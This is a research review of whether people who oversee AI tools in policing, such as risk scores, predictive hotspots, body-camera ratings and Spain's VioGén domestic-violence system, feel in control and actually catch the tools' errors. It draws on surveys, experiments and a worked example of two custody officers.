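In Belgium, Theinert, Snaphaan and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping police officers' anticipated experiences and attitudes towards place-based big data policing*, surveyed 522 officers from 20 Flemish police departments before a large field test of software that predicts where and when crime is more likely. The officers could therefore report only what they expected. Answers differed slightly between officers in different positions. The survey summary lists attitudes, self-reported knowledge and ethical considerations, but no measure of control. Asking the same officers about overruling the software before and after such a test could show whether experience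 makes them feel more or less able to reject a prediction.

### Having a say in what the force buys

In *Beyond Use-Cases*, Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024) asked about control at a higher level. In 2023 they interviewed 40 people from Police Scotland: 15 operational officers, 20 data practitioners and five leaders. Participants imagined how the next five to ten years would go if data science met, exceeded or fell short of their expectations.

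Police Scotland practitioners generally wanted the force to use more data science but distanced themselves from facial recognition and risk assessment, according to the University of Oxford's *Police Scotland practitioners advocate for systemic overhaul in data science integration*. They were more concerned about poor data, disagreement between leaders and frontline staff over goals, and the danger that police work that is hard to count would lose its value. They also feared that a tool could spread to divisions without the expertise to check it for bias and accuracy.

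Having a say in whether a force adopts a tool is closest to what the EU's expert group calls "human in command", and it is separate from being able to overrule the tool. A custody officer may be free to reject any score from a risk assessment tool even if she had no say in whether her force bought it, and a manager who helped choose the tool may never see a case file.

The interviews also give a reason not to assume that people will use the freedom they have. Staff looking for a particular person often searched a database of vulnerable people instead of the crime database built for the purpose, because the crime database was slower and harder to use. They accepted results that might be less relevant.

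Data practitioners were overrepresented. Police Scotland could review the findings before publication, but Kearney and colleagues say it requested only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

### When the software rates the officer

In research on body-worn cameras, the officers surveyed are often the ones the AI assesses. In *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review*, Watts, del Pozo and colleagues (2025) studied two Arizona police departments that used Truleo, a program that transcribes audio from officers' cameras and rates each encounter. An officer is rated "highly professional" for saying at least 25 words before taking official action, without using or threatening force or using impolite language.

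The program cannot rate an encounter as substandard until a supervisor confirms that the officer was impolite and that this broke the department's rules or expectations. The supervisor is the human in the loop and can protect an officer from a false accusation, but this confirmation step does not catch insults that the software misses.

One department turned on Truleo's automatic emails praising officers for highly professional encounters, and the other left them off. About five months later, 84 frontline officers rated statements about Truleo from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Officers in the department with the emails rated it more appropriate, averaging 3.35 against 2.88 in the other department. They also rated it somewhat more acceptable and feasible, but those differences were not statistically significant in the main analysis.

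The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only two departments, so some other difference between them could explain the result. In the department without automatic emails, 42% of officers still reported receiving one, perhaps because supervisors could also send praise through the program.

If the emails did cause the difference, they raised officers' approval of the software without giving officers any new power to dispute its ratings. The higher approval would therefore not be evidence of better oversight. The analysis also left out the supervisors who answered the survey, so it does not show whether the people who confirm the ratings feel able to reject them.

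### The question nobody has asked

The table shows how close each of the main police studies came to measuring control.

| Study | Closest question or topic | Control over using the tool | Control over overruling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowack and colleagues | What investigators would want to check or decide themselves | Not measured | Not measured, though some said they wanted it |
| Sha and colleagues, interviews | Trouble learning the software | Described, not measured | Not measured |
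| Sha and colleagues, experiment | Understanding of the AI and willingness to use it | Not measured | Not measured |
| Theinert and colleagues | Self-reported knowledge | No measure listed | No measure listed |
| Kearney and colleagues | Influence over the force's plans for data science | Not measured | Not measured |
| Watts and colleagues | Whether Truleo "is easy to use" | Partly | Not measured |

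Even the Truleo question is only a partial measure, because the researchers combined it with another question about whether the program is a viable way to give feedback.

The closest thing to a measure of overruling comes from a small Dutch study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025). Twelve retired police officers saw an AI assistant's choice of crime hotspots. One measure counted their trust as appropriate if they followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. It didn't capture whether they felt free to do so, and retired officers no longer have a supervisor to answer to. Serving officers were hard to recruit because discussions around the EU's AI Act made them hesitant to take part. A survey about overruling could have the same problem.

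Such a survey would also have to establish what officers think they are overruling. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, observed a police organisation that had introduced predictive policing along with a new job, the intelligence officer. Intelligence officers were supposed to help their colleagues understand the software's output, but they increasingly used their own judgement to steer police action. Meanwhile, other officers came to believe that the predictions were superior. Officers there who thought they were deferring to the algorithm might therefore have been deferring to an intelligence officer's judgement.

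### What the public means by control

An officer's sense of control is about what she can do herself. The public needs assurance that somebody can prevent or correct a mistake. This could be the officer, her supervisor, a judge or an independent inspector. People may feel reassured to hear that an official makes every decision to refuse a British travel permit, even though the rules leave the official no discretion. They may also distrust a system whose reviewers are very good at catching errors, because they don't know its reviewers exist.

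For its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the security research centre CENTRIC surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over across the United Kingdom online between April and June 2025. About 61% supported police use of AI. While 54.9% trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, only 36.0% trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing.

That gap of 19 percentage points is good evidence that people want the police to keep control of the decision, but it does not mean they think an officer's involvement is enough. Their greatest worry was that the police would blame the AI when something went wrong, which is possible only if the police can deny responsibility for a decision they formally made. Three-quarters wanted a compulsory accountability process before the police deploy AI, and fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability.

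CENTRIC also described 32 uses of AI and asked how much monitoring by an independent body each would need. Demand was lowest for software that buys police uniforms, at 36.7%, and highest for automatic review of evidence, at 63.7%. In the evidence scenario, the AI writes a summary and solicitors decide whether to charge the suspect, although CENTRIC presents it as an example of AI making its own decisions. Most respondents therefore wanted an independent body to monitor the system even when a qualified human made the final decision.

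Explanations reassured fewer people than supervision did, and no measure reassured a majority. While 30.4% said that explaining and justifying the AI would give them considerable or very high trust, 38.5% said the same of close monitoring and 40.0% of effective accountability.

A Swiss survey offered more precise choices. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision, including medical diagnoses, loans and the release of prisoners. The figures are averages across all seven.

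| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| Human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| Human decides without AI | 18% | 26% |

The remaining 1–2% did not know. For high-stakes decisions such as releasing a prisoner, about 40% wanted no AI in 2023. None of the seven decisions concerned policing, so prisoner release is the closest comparison.

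The launch of ChatGPT may explain the change, but two surveys are not enough to separate its effect from that of other events in those 17 months. If opinion can change this much so quickly, the 2023 figures may not reflect what people think now.

In the second arrangement, the human "should always check the decision", but many real systems with a human on the loop provide only for occasional intervention. The survey had no option for a human who formally decides but usually accepts the AI's advice. The 41% who chose a human with AI advice were probably imagining someone who thinks about each case, so their answers do not show support for a custody officer who approves nearly every score.

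### Human involvement compared with accuracy and results

When people choose between whole systems, they weigh human involvement against other advantages. A conjoint experiment tests this by asking people to choose between descriptions that differ in several features at once, then inferring from their choices how much each feature matters. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes one with 2,143 people in the UK, about systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits.

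More human involvement generally made respondents more willing to accept AI, but lower cost and higher accuracy mattered more. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to limit the human role, evidently because they worried about bias in officials as well as in software.

This suggests that people value a human check partly because they expect it to improve decisions. If they learned that reviewers were making an accurate system worse, some would probably prefer fewer reviews. But the ranking depends on the options in the experiment, since a large saving can outweigh a small change in human involvement. People may also care less about cost when deciding whether to arrest someone than when deciding whether to let someone park outside their house.

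An older experiment, *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), found that whether a police action succeeds strongly influences trust in the decision behind it. In November 2020, 642 UK residents read about either a sergeant considering a stop and search or an inspector considering whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm, and the action either succeeded or failed.

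People trusted the hotspot decision much less when it came from the algorithm than when the inspector used her own expertise. Average trust was −0.41 for the algorithm and 0.19 for the inspector, on a scale where zero is roughly the average for all participants. For the stop and search decision, the averages were almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.12. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people who know about racial disparities in stop and search may be more open to an algorithm in those decisions.

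An officer acted in every version of the experiment, although the researchers describe it as a comparison between human and algorithmic decisions. Participants did not learn whether the officer had checked the algorithm's advice or could have rejected it. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an officer relies on software, but it did not test their reaction to software acting without a human in the loop.

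Success raised trust about equally whether the officer relied on experience or the algorithm. But a search that turns up burglary tools can look justified even if the sergeant had poor grounds for it. A force could therefore gain public trust through a run of good results without an effective way to catch its errors.

### How would the check work in practice?

Survey respondents usually have to accept the human check as described, but participants in a one-day workshop in Britain could ask what it would involve. The workshop, reported by Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to discuss 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. In mixed groups, they rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

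Participants were open to most of the proposals, as long as the police met certain conditions. For example, they generally accepted live facial recognition for serious crime if there were human oversight, openness about who was on the watchlist, and checks for bias. But groups discussing software for recruiting officers complained that people propose a human in the loop without explaining how it would work. Someone in the discussion of body-camera reviews pointed out that supervisors might not have the resources to review the footage properly and could come to rely too much on the AI.

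All four participant groups that rated reoffending scores chose "unacceptable", and two others gave no rating. Participants doubted that the scores would prevent reoffending and thought bias was built into them. They suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. Having a custody officer correct every wrong arrest record would not answer this objection, because it concerns the purpose of the score.

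The organisers recruited mainly through networks connected with a police plan to reduce racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues warn forces not to cite the ratings as evidence of public approval.

Participants asked about transcripts of interviews and calls, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" Suppose an officer needs three hours to type up a one-hour interview, and software produces a transcript in a minute. Checking the transcript against the recording at normal speed still takes an hour, or longer if there are mistakes to correct. The force saves up to two hours per interview if the officer checks the transcript, and almost three if she doesn't.

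## Does the power to intervene lead people to catch the system's errors?

Officers and the public both want a person to be able to reject what the software produces. Experiments can show how people use that power, because researchers can compare people who are allowed to change an output with people who are not, and often know which outputs are wrong. In general, being allowed to intervene makes people more willing to use a system and more satisfied with it, but does much less to help them catch its errors.

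### A very small adjustment is enough

People often abandon a statistical model once they learn it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 American school students had done in a national maths test. The results were percentiles, so a student at 70 had done better than 70% of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's social position, and could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a model that used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

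When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The researchers repeated the experiment online with 816 people and varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
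| 10 | 71% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.3 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by two percentiles gives them almost no control when the model is off by 17.5. Someone who moved every forecast the full two percentiles in the right direction would still be off by about 15.5. Still, nearly as many people chose this option as chose an adjustment five times as large. A police force could probably make a risk score more acceptable to its officers in the same way, by giving them an override that corrects very little.

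In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process afterward than those who had to accept them. People who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were just as satisfied as those who could change them freely.

Whether being able to adjust the model improved accuracy depended on what people would have done otherwise. In the first two experiments, those who could adjust the model made better forecasts, because fewer of them relied on their own judgement instead, which was much worse. In the first round of the third experiment, everyone had to use the model, and people who could change its forecasts freely did worse than people who could not change them at all. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but think this may be worthwhile if it gets people to use the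 model.

That trade-off is reasonable for a company whose staff would otherwise ignore a good model. A police force usually shows officers the score whether they want it or not, so it gains less from their willingness to use the software and has more reason to ask whether their changes improve the result.

### More confident and less accurate

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task to compare full delegation with human review. Just over half of the 292 participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and the average age was 24.

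Participants could take recommendations from a statistical model or from a person who had done the task earlier. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. They also told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

In one group, 108 people delegated the decision, so the recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 people were in the loop. The recommendation was already filled in on their screen, and they could submit it or change it freely. Everyone made 20 predictions, picked a source before each block of five, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers were right.

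| | Delegated | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their own predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 of a percentile, but the group that felt more confident made the larger errors.

The people in the loop changed 63% of the recommendations, typically by about 11 percentiles, so they were not simply approving what they saw. However, they showed mild automation bias. When they changed a recommendation, they moved the model's by 10.5 percentiles on average and the other person's nearly identical ones by 11.4.

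The freedom to make changes made the model more attractive and, separately, reduced accuracy by allowing people to make good recommendations worse. Accuracy cannot have fallen because more people chose the model, since both sources were equally good. Dietvorst's participants gained from choosing the model only because the alternative was their own unaided forecast.

The experiment also tested whether people are better at monitoring a source they have chosen themselves. In 40% of cases, people in the loop received the source they had not chosen. Their changes were no more accurate when they received the source they had chosen.

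### Why the changes did more harm than good

The people in the loop had no information that the model lacked. If one of them changes a recommendation by 11 percentiles without knowing which direction is right, a recommendation that was 26 percentiles off will end up either 15 or 37 off, which still averages 26. One that was only 4 off will end up 7 or 15 off, an average of 11. Uninformed changes therefore make good recommendations worse on average and leave bad ones about as far off as before.

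Participants changed very wrong recommendations slightly less often than others: 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did change a very wrong recommendation, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. Reviewers could still be useful if they left small errors alone and stopped the large ones, but Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

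This result probably reflects the kind of errors involved as much as the people judging them. The model is far off when a student does much better or worse than the nine facts suggest, and someone reading the same nine facts cannot foresee that. All participants also judged the same 20 students, so the result depends on about five who were especially hard to predict, and it might have been different with another five.

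A custody officer can be better placed to catch errors than the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. If a reoffending score wrongly counts an arrest of the suspect's brother, a date of birth in the file may reveal the mistake. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and better information could change the outcome. Their experiment is most relevant to reviewers who see only the information the software used, such as an officer who has a list of risk factors but no time to open the file.

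Participants still wanted a person involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75. They may not have realised that the human check had made the predictions worse, or they may have valued it for other reasons.

### Dutch officers and the getaway route

Unlike students predicting maths results, police officers have relevant professional experience and hold opinions about crime before any software advises them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested how such opinions affect officers' trust in a recommendation. They recruited 124 Dutch officers through four local police departments in May and June 2021.

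Each officer read up to three short cases: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects were fleeing, and the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two places. An imitation AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended which place to go to.

The experiment had a 2×2 design with four groups. The recommendation either fitted or contradicted what officers would normally think, and it came either with or without an explanation. In the robbery, for example, officers interviewed beforehand said that such offenders nearly always escape in fast cars by motorway, so a recommendation to cover the road near the motorway fitted their judgement and one to cover the other road contradicted it.

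Officers rated how far they trusted each recommendation from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings across 294 completed cases:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations about 0.4 points more when these matched their own judgment. Explanations had no statistically detectable effect. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted, with the odds of choosing the recommended place about 28% higher for each additional point of trust (plausible range 1% to 62%).

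Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. Officers could stop a bad recommendation that contradicts their experience, but would probably miss one that repeats their own prejudice. They would also be hard to persuade when a fair and accurate system contradicts them.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Officers rated even the unwelcome recommendations close to 5 out of 7, so they hardly dismissed them. An officer who went to the motorway on the software's advice might have gone there anyway. The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation, which could have helped to show whether the advice changed officers' choices, but the researchers left that group out of the analysis because it did not test any of their hypotheses.

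The suspects did not exist, so neither place was the correct one. The study therefore shows whom officers believed but not whether they caught errors. Distrusting advice that contradicts long experience can be sensible. If robbers nearly always take the motorway, an officer should want a good reason to wait somewhere else.

The small study of retired Dutch officers, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, found something similar. Half the participants wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. Some welcomed its advice because it agreed with them.

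### When the advice fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. The term comes from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Their participants received either an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted the prediction.

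The first experiment tested 605 citizens for automation bias. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 citizens, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

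The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this was because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal had broken shortly before, so officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore mixed. Police officers favoured advice that fitted their professional experience, but civil servants did not favour advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype. Both results could be right. Officers may see nothing wrong with relying on what they know about robbers, while officials who have just read about a discrimination scandal have an obvious reason to be careful about ethnicity. That care may not last after the scandal leaves the news.

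The finding that people did not show automation bias also needs careful interpretation, because researchers define the term differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people believed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. A police officer who accepts wrong scores from software as readily as wrong tips from colleagues would not show that bias, but would still let the errors through.

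### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a more direct test, in which some of the advice was definitely wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

Each cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and taken the same test in 2022. The main comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer without help.

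Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice, but the difference between the groups remained when the model allowed for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. None of these five factors predicted who would follow wrong advice.

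Kahn and colleagues think military training probably explains the difference, but the experiment did not test this. Cadets may differ from other young people in many ways before their training begins. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

The study also looked at the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. Cadets and the public appeared equally prone to this mistake, with cadets making it in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that making people less likely to follow bad advice does not automatically make them more willing to accept good advice.

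This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, a figure of 44% would mean that participants rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet, which is close to the 516 rounds in the analysis.

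The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5% of rounds) than when they said it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. Trusting a tested system more is often sensible outside the laboratory, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's claims about a product could mislead a police officer in the same way.

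### Screeners who learn to ignore alarms

Airport security staff have far more practice than cadets at deciding whether to trust a machine's output. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 professional screeners a simulated X-ray task with software that raised an alarm for possible explosives, and varied how reliable the alarms were.

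In one version, the software flagged 20% of harmless bags, and only three alarms in ten were correct. Screeners working with it could overrule the software, and they ignored about half of the true alarms for explosives that were hard to see, where they most needed the warnings.

The screeners had learned, correctly, that most alarms were false, but they applied that lesson to bags whose contents they could not judge well themselves. This is different from automation bias and from loyalty to an earlier belief. Reviewers at the imaginary airport described at the start, where only one alert in 112 was correct, would have even more reason to stop believing alerts. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half the alarms are correct.

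### The officer who follows only welcome advice

Suppose two custody officers each review 1,000 reoffending scores, which are either "high" or "low", and 100 of the scores are wrong. Officer D accepts every score without reading the file. Officer E forms a quick impression of each suspect and overrules the score only when it doesn't match that impression.

The software learned from past police records, so its scores reflect some of the same assumptions that Officer E holds. His impression matches 70 of the 100 wrong scores and 730 of the 900 correct ones.

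| | Officer D accepts everything | Officer E accepts what he already thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scores overruled | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong scores put right | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct scores spoiled | 0 of 900 | 170 of 900 |
| Errors left after review | 100 | 240 |

Officer E has good reasons to feel in control. He has overruled the software 200 times, and nobody stopped him. He has never signed a score he disagreed with. If a researcher asked him to rate how far he could enter a different score and how far the decision was up to him, he could honestly give the highest rating for both. His supervisor might also take the 200 overrides as a sign of careful review.

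Yet he corrects only 30% of the software's errors, and he makes all 1,000 decisions just as he would have without it. The software mainly makes him more confident, because its output matched his judgment 800 times, including 70 times when both were wrong. If he dislikes people from a particular housing estate and the software overrates their risk, he will see those scores as confirmation.

Officer E's method would leave fewer errors than Officer D's if E's first impressions were more accurate than the software. He would feel equally in control either way, so his sense of control does not show which officer he is.

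The two officers need different help. Officer D uses too little of her own judgement, so the force should get her to look at the evidence before she accepts a score. It could give her more time or fewer cases, or stop pre-filling her answer. It could also ask her to decide before she sees the score, an approach that *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested with members of the public.

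Officer E already relies on his own judgement, so telling him to think for himself would not help. Recording his first impression might make him less willing to change it. He needs an outside check, such as a colleague who assesses the same file separately, or an audit that includes the scores he accepted. The force could also compare how often he overrules scores for different groups of suspects, and hide details that are irrelevant to the risk but likely to trigger a stereotype.

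Generic training about automation bias could make Officer E worse. If it teaches him to be more sceptical of the software, he will probably apply that scepticism to the scores he already dislikes. Teaching officers to trust accurate software would help him but could make Officer D even less careful.

A force can find out which problem it has by planting some wrong scores that look plausible to an experienced officer and others that look surprising. An officer with automation bias will tend to miss both kinds, while one who adheres selectively will catch the surprising errors and miss the plausible ones. Officer E would do very well on a test that used only surprising errors.

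### Would the results hold in a real police station?

Most of these experiments involved few decisions and low stakes. Sele and Chugunova's participants risked losing a few francs, while an officer who wrongly releases a dangerous man may face an inquiry. The prospect of an inquiry could make the officer more careful, but it could also lead her to choose whichever answer is easier to defend. Selten and colleagues point out that officers in the field often work in small teams and may have to decide quickly, conditions that a survey completed alone does not reproduce.

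The participants also saw too few cases to develop a habit. The Dutch officers completed no more than three, and the cadets ten. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used very reliable systems. An officer who has approved 2,000 correct scores may treat the next one quite differently from an officer using the software for the first time.

Errors were also unusually common in the cadets' experiment, where the advice was random and wrong half the time. People who notice that many errors soon become wary. Police software that was wrong so often would probably not stay in use for long, and errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Reviewers of a good system could therefore accept a larger share of its wrong answers than the 8% that the cadets accepted.

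Other differences favour real officers, who may have information that the software lacks. An officer may have spoken to the suspect that morning or know that he has moved back in with his former partner, whereas the maths forecasters could not ask a student's teacher for more information. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve a forecast when people have important information of this kind.

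Professionals do not all behave the same way. The Dutch officers and the airport screeners both had relevant experience, and the screeners' experience contributed to their mistakes. The cadets did better than the public, but they were still students, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

Experiments about criminal defendants are closer to police work than those about maths results, though their participants were not necessarily officials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who received advice were more accurate than those who did not, but their own input left them less accurate than the algorithm alone. The maths forecasts showed the same pattern.

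The studies are also limited by their older tools. Most participants saw a number, a place on a map or a one-line answer from a fairly simple or imaginary system. Current models can write a fluent case summary with reasons for each conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Someone else's arrest may be harder to spot in a persuasive page of text than in a list of records, but none of the police experiments tested this.

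The results therefore cannot provide a correction rate for any particular police force. They do show that being free to change a system's outputs does not by itself make people good at choosing which ones to change, even in a simple task where participants could enter any answer and had no supervisor to fear.

### Nobody has measured both in the same people

None of these experiments measured both perceived control and the correction rate in the same people, and no published study appears to have done so with police or security staff. Several of the experiments measured a related feeling and some form of performance.

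Sele and Chugunova had the best measure of performance, because they knew the true result for every student, but they asked about confidence in the predictions, not perceived control. They also compared the averages of two groups. The group with more power was more confident and less accurate, but this does not show that the most confident individuals made the worst changes. Dietvorst and colleagues measured satisfaction and confidence, and Selten and colleagues measured trust in recommendations that were neither right nor wrong.

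Two experiments tested whether people's attitudes to AI predict how they handle wrong advice, and the results differed. In one, trust in AI did not predict which participants followed wrong advice about aircraft. In the other, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI, and those who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions. The second experiment was larger and used a different task, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Both concern people's opinions of AI, not their sense of control over it.

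In the labelling experiment, people also corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. For a custody officer, that effort might be a written explanation or a second signature. The experiment involved an actual obstacle, however, and the researchers could see its effect without asking people how much control they felt.

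## How often do officers overrule a risk score at work?

Spanish police accepted about 95% of the risk scores that VioGén, an interior ministry program, gave to women who reported violence by a partner or former partner. The figure dates from 2014, when officers had more freedom to change a score than they had a few years later. It does not show whether officers changed the right scores, though critics often cite it as proof that they defer to the software.

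The ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments with it, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that introduced VioGén's successor, VioGén 2.

### From the interview to the patrol

When a woman makes a complaint, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. The version police began using in March 2019 has 35 indicators, which the officer marks as present or absent. *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the ministry's manual for officers, explains each one. Some concern the violence, such as the use of weapons or an increase in threats over the past six months. Others concern the man's jealousy, criminal record or suicidal thoughts, the woman's vulnerability,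 and any children. The last indicator is whether she thinks he could attack her very violently or even kill her.

VioGén gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those present. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, declined to disclose the exact formula. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the thresholds for the previous version. A total above 9.353 meant low risk, above 21.886 medium, above 34.715 high and above 45.284 extreme. A woman with a total of 21.5 was therefore rated low risk, and a single indicator that the officer had wrongly marked as absent could have kept her out of the medium group.

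The designers set these thresholds so that few women in danger would fall into the lowest level, and so that the size of each group would fit the resources available to protect them. An officer who approves a "low" score is therefore also accepting someone else's decision about how much protection the police can provide.

Since 2019, VioGén has run a second calculation, the H scale, to check for signs of lethal violence in cases that the first calculation rates as medium risk or below. The H scale can automatically raise these cases to medium or high risk. VioGén then prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the result.

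The final level determines what the police must do. The table combines Eticas' case figures with some of the compulsory measures for each level. The measures come from *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry.

| Risk level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Examples of police protection | Routine reassessment |
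|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 45.3% | Information about her rights and advice on protecting herself | None listed |
| Low | 41.8% | A 24-hour contact number and occasional phone calls | Every 60 days |
| Medium | 12.0% | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, and an escort to court if needed | Every 30 days |
| High | 0.8% | Frequent patrols and some checks on the man's movements | Within 7 days |
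| Extreme | 0.02% | Permanent protection and close monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

The score also goes to prosecutors and judges, who may rely on it when they decide whether to order the man to stay away.

### A figure from 2014

The EDPS attributes the 95% figure to an external audit by Eticas. The ministry never gave the auditors access to its data, so they took the number from Jorge Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. González Álvarez and colleagues cite the same thesis, and Zurita Bayona contributed to their book. Officials also gave the New York Times a figure of about 95% for a 2024 investigation that The Star republished. They may have used newer records or repeated the old number.

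The thesis predates two major revisions of the form, the introduction of the H scale, and a change in what officers were allowed to do. In 2018, González Álvarez and colleagues wrote that an officer who disagreed could choose whatever level they thought most appropriate, as long as they gave reasons. The ministry's 2020 manual says officers may correct the result only "al alza", or upwards, and Eticas also reports that they can raise a score but cannot lower it. The rule probably changed with the new protocol of March 2019.

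Eticas mixes the two periods when it concludes that officers increase the risk level in 5% of cases. Some of the 2014 changes could have been reductions, so officers may have raised fewer than 5% of scores.

The change also means that an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it alone, and the log will record this as agreement. If officers still change 5% of scores, they must be raising a larger share than in 2014, unless nobody lowered any then. The percentage could therefore stay the same even if officers are using their judgement very differently.

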